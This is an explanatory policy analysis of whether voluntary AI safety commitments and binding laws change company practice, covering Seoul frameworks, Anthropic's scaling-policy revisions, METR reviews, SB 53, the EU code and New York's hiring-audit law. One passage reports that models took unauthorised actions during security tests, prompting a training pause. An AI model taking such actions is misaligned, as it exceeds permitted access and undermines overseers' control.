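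Vague wording made the scoring harder. Companies promised to "commit generally" to empowering their safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children, and it is difficult to say what would break such a promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions before discussing the rest. If they had given out points at random, at the study's average rate, they would have agreed on about half.

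The scope was also unclear. The July 2023 text covers models more powerful than GPT-4 and all others then released. Read literally, this meant that most of the commitments did not apply if a signatory released a slightly weaker model. The September version instead used each company's own best model as the benchmark.

Companies also interpreted the promises loosely when reporting their progress. Meta said it had kept the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave points only for sharing beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, without saying that the scheme covered its AI systems.

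### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The promises that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check. Sixteen companies, nine of which had also signed the White House commitments, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not, it would not develop or deploy the model. Unlike the NIST framework, the Seoul commitments called for such thresholds, but they still let each company choose its own.

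Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one a few days before the Seoul summit in May 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the deadline or on the day the Paris summit opened. xAI published a draft on the opening day, promised a final version within three months and took about six. By late 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, according to Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit. Several signatories, including Mistral, Samsung and IBM, were not among them.

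This is better evidence of an effect than any of the White House scores. Most of these companies had no such document before, and it is hard to explain why so many published one in the same ten days except by the deadline. A voluntary promise can get companies to publish a document if it specifies which one and by when.

The companies' frameworks were fairly weak. Stelling and colleagues scored them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The frameworks generally set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and did not specify what capabilities would make the company pause. Nobody should have expected scores near 100%, because the criteria come from industries with much more experience of measuring their risks, but a company could have reached 52% just by copying the best practices in other companies' frameworks.

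The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation, graded eight developers on their wider safety practices in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five, including Meta and xAI, got a D or D−.

Publishing a framework does not show that a company follows it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said that it was fulfilling them, and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to be open about how they carry them out, but the text sets no deadline and lets them withhold sensitive commercial information, so both sides could cite it.

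### What the revisions changed

A company can revise a framework it wrote itself. Anthropic's revisions are the easiest to follow because its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists those made since 2023.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that significantly advances AI development | Tighter |
| October 2024 | Moved comprehensive assessments from every three months to every six | Looser |
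| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Looser |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard must stop | Looser |
| February 2026 | Replaced fixed conditions for continuing with public goals and regular risk reports | Looser on stopping, tighter on reporting |
| April 2026 | Let the trust that helps oversee the company request outside reviews | Tighter |
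| July 2026 | Required the company to disclose when it redacts a public risk report | Tighter |

The timing of some changes is suspicious. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before first applying it to a model, Claude Opus 4. It said that the dangers at that level came mainly from users getting round a model's safeguards, and that stolen weights mattered less. That may be right, but a company is poorly placed to judge whether a requirement is too strict when it has to meet it the following week.

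The most important revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* came in February 2026. Under the 2025 text, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. The new version dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member said the new approach avoided tying the company to the mast, although a commitment is meant to bind the company that makes it.

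Anthropic's argument, a version of the replacement effect, is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

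The argument has some force, but it weakens the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company cannot control. That promise had no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic's policy says the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision with the people who would lose most from a pause.

### When Anthropic met its own threshold

One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, because rapid progress could bring other dangers before anyone is prepared for them. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, automation is plausibly a substantial reason, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

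Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling a year's gain. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so the gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July version took effect a week before the date that the company's August risk report covers. In that report, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to acceleration of less than a factor of two.

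Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read a private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR also thought the public version understated the acceleration, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It calculated that the private report's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would be a 76-fold gain instead of an 81-fold one, a difference that nobody could measure reliably. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

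Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the material could accelerate other developers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, gave her personal view in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

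On 10 November Anthropic announced, in a filing for its stock market flotation, that it had met the threshold. Two days later, Zinner found no separate notice in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. In an earlier version of the filing, the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The company based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which may explain why the news appeared there first.

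### What the policy required and what the company did

Under the policy, at this threshold Anthropic will fund ambitious security projects, keep central logs of all critical AI development, use AI to search those logs for threats, and test its models' alignment systematically. Its internal testers must become better at finding ways round its safeguards than all the outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic must also publish risk reports on this work, with at least one independent reviewer.

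By its own assessment, Anthropic has completed at least part of its safety roadmap. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met its goal for internal testing on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, with an automated system that looks for flaws in its biological weapons safeguards.

The policy did not require a pause. Anthropic promises to delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its models, or strong evidence that all its close competitors have contained their risks while it has not. Neither condition obviously held in November 2026. The 2025 policy would have required more, because at a similar threshold it called for security strong enough to stop state-level thieves. The current policy recommends that level of security for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendation alone.

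On 30 November, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. It was moving more than 100 employees from model-building teams to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved. The delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

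So Anthropic did more than its policy required, 20 days after saying it had met the threshold. The policy may have influenced the decision, since weight security and alignment are both on its list for this threshold. But Amodei called the delay proactive, and there were other pressures. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, several prominent safety researchers had broken with it, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared it was not a safe lab. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, and the shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

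Unauthorised actions by its models during security tests also led Anthropic to pause some AI training for several weeks, making it the second of the leading developers to announce such a pause (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). It moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and each reassigned team had to meet set criteria before going back (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

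There is some evidence that a company's own risk categories can also prompt it to act. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI had introduced new safety practices after finding that its Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. "Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's framework. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report.

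Competition still limits how far a company will go alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would include speed limits on AI improving itself, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model can help build the next one. Anthropic itself is trying a 14-day wait. The gap is a rough measure of how much more a company will accept if its rivals must do the same.

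### Who checks the company's verdict

Anthropic itself decides whether it has met a threshold, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve each risk report. Outside reviewers can make mistakes less likely. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR (2026) later said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version broadly as METR's updated review had anticipated. METR, which has no power to penalise anyone, therefore seems to have changed at least a published document.

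The reviewers' independence has limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication and redact any of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The policy now sets better terms for the reviews it requires. Reviewers can publish anything except confidential information, and organisations with a financial interest in Anthropic cannot be reviewers. But Anthropic chooses its reviewers, with the trust's approval, much as polluting plants in Gujarat chose their auditors before the experiment there.

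### The same promises with legal force

Two laws now cover much of what companies promised at Seoul. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover thresholds, safeguards and the security of unreleased weights, among other things.

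The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models. A voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the European Commission in July 2025, shows developers how to meet them. Developers that do not sign the code must still show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

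| Commitment | Who sets the thresholds | What the public sees | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Nobody | Mostly what companies choose to publish | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | Each company | A framework, with sensitive details left out | None |
| SB 53, 2026 | Each company | A framework and a report on each new model, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU code, 2025 | Each company, within a process the code prescribes | At most a summary, while regulators get the full documents | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, since August 2026 |

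SB 53 mainly requires companies to tell the truth about their own rules, not to make those rules strict. A developer can loosen its framework if it publishes the change with a justification within 30 days, so the law would not have prevented Anthropic's February revision. The EU code goes further by requiring signatories to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and to go ahead with a model only if its risks stay within that level.

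The laws have changed what companies publish, though not always by making their existing promises enforceable. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which says that the company handles such laws in other documents. The policy covers only the most severe dangers, such as existential threats. SB 53 has its own definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Breaking the voluntary policy therefore does not automatically break the law.

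This gives companies a reason to put only what they are sure of in the legal document and their more ambitious goals in the voluntary one. Two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The company blamed competition, so the timing does not show that the law caused the change, but a lawyer advising any developer would now scrutinise a firm promise to stop.

The EU code may have more effect on companies that never produced a Seoul framework. Mistral and IBM signed it, and its safety chapter requires a framework from any signatory whose models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. But signatories send these frameworks to the Commission, and outsiders may see little of them.

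Legal force can make an alleged breach of a company's own framework an alleged breach of law. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the watchdog argued that its framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, which it did not think this model could do.

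The argument is much like the one over Google's model card, and vague wording again favoured the company. But this time California's attorney general can investigate and ask a court to decide what the framework means. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The size of the penalties also matters. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is about 26 minutes of revenue, while the EU's maximum is $600 million, or about 11 days. If a six-week delay costs such a company more than 11 days' revenue, even the largest European fine would be cheaper than waiting. But the Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which could cost far more.

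## Whether binding rules change practice or produce paperwork

A maximum fine affects a company's decisions only if somebody might impose it. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to test their hiring software for bias, carries fines that could add up to $547,500 a year. Researchers have studied how employers responded to the law, state auditors have reviewed how the city enforced it, and they mostly found inaction. Few binding rules on AI have been documented this fully.

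### What New York City requires

The city council passed the law in late 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023, after two delays. It covers automated tools that score, rank or sort candidates for hiring or promotion. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates.

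An independent auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer posts a summary on its website and tells candidates which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Candidates can ask for another process, but the employer must provide one only if another law, such as disability law, requires it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

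The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose ratio is 0.70 can publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it may be breaking discrimination law. The council was relying on publicity to push employers to buy fairer tools. It expected applicants to avoid employers with bad ratios, and lawyers and federal regulators to take an interest. This can work only if employers publish their audits and people read them.

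Even an honest audit can miss the gap that matters to applicants, which is the gap in interview rates. If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 of the men and 240 of the women score above it. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 65 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.54. The audit does not have to include that second ratio.

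### Why silence proves nothing

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices in October and November 2023 as if they were applying for jobs. They spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

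The law leaves employers to judge for themselves whether it covers them, so it doesn't follow that about 95% of employers were breaking it. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that a tool counts only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, the most important factor, or a reason to override other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score a weight of 40%, an interview 35% and references 25% is covered. If the employer changes the weights to 33%, 34% and 33%, it is no longer covered, although it would probably hire much the same people.

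Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has no audit on its website and outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law. The employer may not use hiring software, may use it in a way that falls outside the law's definition, may never have heard of the law, or may be breaking it deliberately. Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they can't work out how many fail to, because they don't know how many the law covers.

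The researchers also wrote to employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had kept them out of its New York hiring to comply. A count of audits would miss this change in conduct.

The sample consisted mainly of employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. These limits matter less for the audits, which employers must post publicly.

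Some employers seem to have had an audit done and then hidden it. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the results. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report showing two ratios below 0.8. Withholding a bad result makes financial sense. Suppose an employer with a ratio of 0.70 thinks it has a 1% chance of paying the maximum fine for a full year, which gives an expected fine of about $5,500. If publishing the ratio raises its chance of losing a $2 million discrimination case by two percentage points, the expected cost of publishing is $40,000. The law therefore gives employers with the worst results the strongest reason not to publish them.

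### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year looking for every audit published under the law. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit. Wright and colleagues had found reports from 14 employers within a month of the law taking effect, so most employers that complied seem to have done so early, and few others followed.

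Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 per cent of the 116 audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8, whereas Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios out of 386. These findings conflict less than they seem to. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 each, so even if the nine low ratios were scattered at random, about half the reports would contain at least one. This probably does not explain the whole difference, because Gerchick and colleagues counted audits rather than reports, and a report can contain several audits. All their low ratios came from comparisons involving race rather than sex alone.

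The bigger problem is the data behind the ratios. Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked that information for some of the people the tool had assessed. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing applicants could move each ratio. If *x* applicants have no recorded group, the selection rate for group *a* must lie between these limits:

selected / (applied + *x*) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + *x*) / (applied + *x*)

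Suppose a tool passes 200 of 500 men (40%) and 170 of 500 women (34%), a ratio of 0.85. Another 300 applicants did not state their sex. If all 300 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 170 out of 800 (21%) and the ratio would be 0.53. If it passed them all, the ratio would be 1.47. By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%. Employers know how many of the missing applicants passed, so auditors could narrow the range by publishing that number.

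Some audits were barely tests. If an employer has too little data of its own, the auditor may use test data, and 16% of the reports relied on it. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which can't reveal anything about the tool. Employers that share a vendor may also pool their data, so an employer can post an audit with few or none of its own applicants. Reports from JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies appeared to include results from the same analysis. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above one, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the city's rules require.

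Employers must repeat the audit every year they use the tool. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools, but outsiders cannot tell.

The law produced paperwork, and some of it was informative. It showed that half of a large set of hiring tools had ratios that might draw federal scrutiny, which nobody could have known before 2023. But there is no evidence on whether employers bought fairer tools or interviewed different people as a result.

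### An agency that waited for complaints

DCWP mostly enforces rules on shops, deliveries and working conditions. In June 2025 its commissioner told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that it had received no new money for the job. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, described "an education-first approach" and said there had not been many complaints.

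New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had received two complaints under the city's AI hiring law, according to Hoodline (2026), which cited a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. The audit covered the agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Applicants can complain only if they find out that software was involved, and an employer that breaks the notice rule withholds that information. Complaining was also difficult. Auditors tested the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer.

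DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including with the auditors' independence, their methods and where employers had posted the results. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help. The 32 companies were among the minority that had published anything, so DCWP was missing problems in the documents that were easiest to check, and it had not looked for employers that published nothing.

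Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, give the fullest account of the agency's reply. They work for DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so stricter enforcement would be good for their business. DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints and closer checks of audits. But it declined to find out why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential problems the Comptroller had identified. It saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, as one would expect given that it did not look for violations itself.

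Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, whereas the Comptroller concluded that the agency could do so but rarely did.

### Enforcement since the audit

The agency has since become much more active, though not obviously on hiring software. A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, took office in January 2026 and appointed Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run it. Within weeks the agency had won a settlement of more than $5 million from food delivery platforms and a judgment against an employment agency for more than $2.2 million in penalties. Neither case concerned bias audits, and an April review by the law firm Gibson Dunn, *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), does not mention Local Law 144.

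The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that in the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November a law firm was advising companies in the city to list their automated hiring tools, because the agency had more money, more staff and a new analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). No public fine under Local Law 144 appears to have followed so far. If employers now start publishing audits, the change in the enforcer will explain it, because the text of the law is the same.

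New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees. A separate bill, introduced in May, would create an office to receive complaints about AI.

Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires notices instead of audits (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Courts there may consider an employer's bias testing, which gives careful employers some reason to test. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned AI that has the effect of discriminating in employment, even unintentionally, and has required employers to tell workers when they use AI. The state postponed its detailed rules on that notice in June. Illinois prohibits the discriminatory effects that audits under New York's Local Law 144 only measure, but it doesn't require audits,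 so rejected applicants will find those effects hard to prove.

### Laws that did move firms

Privacy law has a better record of changing practice. Mert Demirer and colleagues compared European companies with similar American ones that used the same cloud provider. Two years after the EU's GDPR took effect in May 2018, the European companies were storing 26% less data and doing 15% less computing than they otherwise would have. This is a change in operations, because a firm loses something by storing less data if the data was useful. Practitioners also rank privacy first among their concerns, but that is weak evidence on its own, because legislators tend to act on matters that already worry people.

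The GDPR has also made AI companies change their products. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned about a month later, after OpenAI had published more information on how it used personal data and given Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts after the Irish regulator asked it to. Meta went ahead the following year, with a way for users to object.

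The results were more mixed on websites. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that sites cut their use of outside technology vendors, such as advertising trackers, by about 15% in the week after the GDPR took effect, but vendor use had returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018. Midas Nouwens and colleagues studied consent pop-ups on popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met minimal legal requirements, such as making it as easy to refuse as to accept. Millions of sites had put up a banner, but far fewer had given visitors a real choice.

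The GDPR differs from Local Law 144 in two ways. Almost any organisation that handles personal data knows the GDPR covers it, even if it is unsure of the details. And the authorities can demand documents, order a company to stop processing data, and fine it up to 4% of its global turnover.

A law can also work without an active regulator if people can sue. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get consent before collecting biometric data such as face scans, and it lets individuals sue for damages, a right that New York's Local Law 144 doesn't give job applicants. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under the Illinois law over its photo-tagging feature. In November 2021, months after a judge approved the settlement, it shut the feature down and said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people. The lawsuit may not have been the only reason, because Facebook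 cited broader concerns about facial recognition and unclear rules.

The closest comparison to Local Law 144 is probably the British rule that, since 2017, has required employers with at least 250 employees to publish the gap between men's and women's average pay. Neither law sets a standard that the published results must meet. But British employers can tell whether the rule covers them by counting their staff, every report goes on one government website, and the equality regulator can see which employers haven't reported. More than 10,000 employers reported in the first year. The regulator wrote to about 1,500 that had missed the deadline, and by August 2018 it said that every employer it believed the rule covered had reported.

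Jack Blundell compared employers just above and below the 250-employee threshold and found that the rule also narrowed the gap between men's and women's pay by about 1.6 percentage points, mainly because men's pay grew more slowly. Some employers also filed improbable figures, such as identical averages for men and women. Requiring employers to publish figures can change what they do even when the rule sets no target, though not always as legislators intended.

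### Preparing for a law that has not started

Possible regulation may also influence firms before it becomes law. In an experiment with more than 1,000 American managers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and colleagues randomly showed some of them information about possible AI regulation. Those managers put more weight on safety, privacy, bias and transparency than the others did. They also intended to spend more on planning how to use AI, including the ethics of using it, but to adopt less of it and spend less on training staff. These were stated intentions in a survey, so their firms may not have acted on them.

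Expecting a law seems to help people who already wanted to do governance work, such as the startup that prepared early for the EU AI Act and the practitioners who cite coming rules to win budgets. Whether it changes what anyone else does is less clear.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education, should be a strong test because they demand so much. A company that sells hiring software must manage the software's risks throughout its life, use suitable data, write technical documentation, keep automatic logs, make human oversight possible and meet appropriate standards of accuracy and security. It must then assess whether the system conforms to the Act and register it in an EU database. For most high-risk uses, the provider does this assessment itself. The employer must assign competent people to oversee the software, monitor it and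 tell workers about it. The maximum fines are the same as for developers of general-purpose models.

The EU AI Act deals better than New York does with firms deciding for themselves whether they are covered. A provider can decide that its product is not high-risk if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if the product profiles people, as most software that ranks candidates does. Under the 2024 text, a provider that claims the exemption must record its reasoning and still register the system, which would give regulators a list of the firms that had exempted themselves. The Commission proposed dropping that registration in 2025, and member states' governments objected.

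These duties were set to apply to hiring software from August 2026. In July 2025 the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed a delay that November. It became law in late July 2026, less than a week before the original date, and moved the start date for hiring software to December 2027.

Nobody appears to have measured what firms did next. A firm's best response would have depended on how much preparation it had already done. A vendor that needed a year to prepare should have started by August 2025, and would have done about a quarter of the work when the Commission proposed a delay. It could then postpone the rest, at the risk that legislators would not agree to the delay in time. A vendor that had finished had nothing left to postpone. The delay therefore helped late starters most,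 and firms that remember this will probably start later next time.

Researchers could still test whether the deadline was driving compliance work at vendors of hiring software. The amendment did not postpone the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, so those developers can serve as a comparison group. If vendors cut their advertisements for compliance staff after November 2025 and model developers did not, the deadline was probably driving the work. If both kept advertising, vendors may have had other reasons, such as customers who ask for evidence.

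### The same form, voluntary and then mandatory

In most comparisons between voluntary guidance and law, the two also differ in content. The British government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a rare exception. It is a form on which a public body describes an algorithmic tool, including what it does, what data it uses, how staff are involved and what could go wrong. The government introduced the standard as voluntary in November 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024, without changing its purpose.

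| Date | Status | Records in the public register |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Voluntary | 0 |
| Late November 2024 | Mandatory for nine months | 9 |
| December 2024 | Mandatory | 23 |
| January 2025 | Mandatory | 33 |

The requirement alone did very little. In November 2024 *The Guardian* reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the form became mandatory. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, admitted the public sector had not taken the matter seriously enough. Within three weeks the government published 14 more records, along with guidance on which tools departments had to include and what they could leave out. A parliamentary committee reported that there were 33 records by January, nearly four times as many as in November, but still thought progress was slow.

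Publicity, ministerial attention and clearer instructions all arrived within weeks of each other, so nobody can say which mattered most. Departments had probably been preparing some of the records for months, but the timing suggests that they needed more than an order. The mandate is a limited test of law, since it is government policy and carries no fines. A completed form also does not show that a tool has improved.

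The register is probably still incomplete. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, found in a 2023 survey that 37% of the 87 public bodies that responded had already deployed AI. Because departments report their own tools, a missing record is as hard to interpret as a missing audit in New York. New York City has the same problem with its own agencies. According to City & State (2026), a state audit found that the city relies on them to report the AI they use, although the city said its latest annual report listed a record number of tools.

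### Inspections and penalties

The clearest evidence on what enforcement adds comes from workplace safety. California's safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. The same safety rules applied to both groups. Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards, and their injury costs were 26% lower. The researchers detected no loss of jobs, sales or wages.

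Their 2012 result shows that a rule's effect can depend heavily on inspections. The workplaces were already under a legal duty, yet inspections still prevented injuries. Inspections may not work as well for AI, because a safety inspector can see an unguarded saw, whereas somebody inspecting a hiring tool needs data, access and some statistical training.

Inspections seem to work better when they lead to penalties. Amelia Haviland and colleagues found that injuries at Pennsylvania manufacturers fell by about a fifth a year in the two years after an inspection with a fine, but found no such fall after inspections without one. This comparison is weaker than the Californian one because fines were not assigned at random. A firm with an obvious hazard is more likely to be fined, and its safety is also easier to improve.

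An agency with few inspectors can also use publicity. For some years the federal safety regulator issued a press release whenever it proposed a fine above a set amount, usually $40,000. Johnson compared firms with fines just above and just below that amount. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations at their next inspections. It would have taken about 210 inspections to achieve the same improvement. One well-publicised case under Local Law 144 might therefore improve compliance more than years of information sessions, if other employers recognised their own conduct in it.

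DCWP's emphasis on education was reasonable in itself, but the agency did not combine it with regular inspections. In 2016, Natalie Schell-Busey and three colleagues reviewed research on deterring corporate crime and found that laws or punishments alone had little consistent effect. Combinations of measures were more reliable, and regular inspections together with education or cooperation looked promising.

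### Which features matter

The cases differ in many ways besides their rules, but they suggest that three features do much of the work.

| Rule | Scope | What outsiders can check | Who looked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Each employer judges how much weight its tool carries | Only the audits that employers post, on separate websites | DCWP, rarely | 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit |
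| British pay-gap reports | 250 or more employees | Every report, on one website | The equality regulator, which pursued missing employers | Near-universal reporting and a slightly smaller gap |
| British algorithm records | Tools that influence decisions about the public | One register, but no full list of tools | Journalists, MPs and a central government team | From 9 records to 33 in about two months |
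| Californian safety rules | Workplaces in the state | Physical conditions, on a visit | Inspectors, at random | 9.4% fewer injuries |

When a rule's scope is clear, a regulator can treat a missing report as evidence that something is wrong, as when a British employer with 300 staff files nothing. But a sharp threshold also encourages firms to stay just outside it. French firms take on extra legal duties when they reach 50 employees, and an unusually large number have 49. A scope that depends on how employers describe their own decisions is worse, because an employer can escape the rule by changing only the description.

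New York could keep its flexible definition and still fix much of this by making every large employer file a short statement each year. The statement would either link to an audit or declare that the employer uses no covered tool. A false declaration would be a specific claim that a regulator could disprove, and American regulators have already punished claims of this kind in cases about AI. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a related change, in which employers would send their audits to the enforcing agency and the agency would publish them all in one place.

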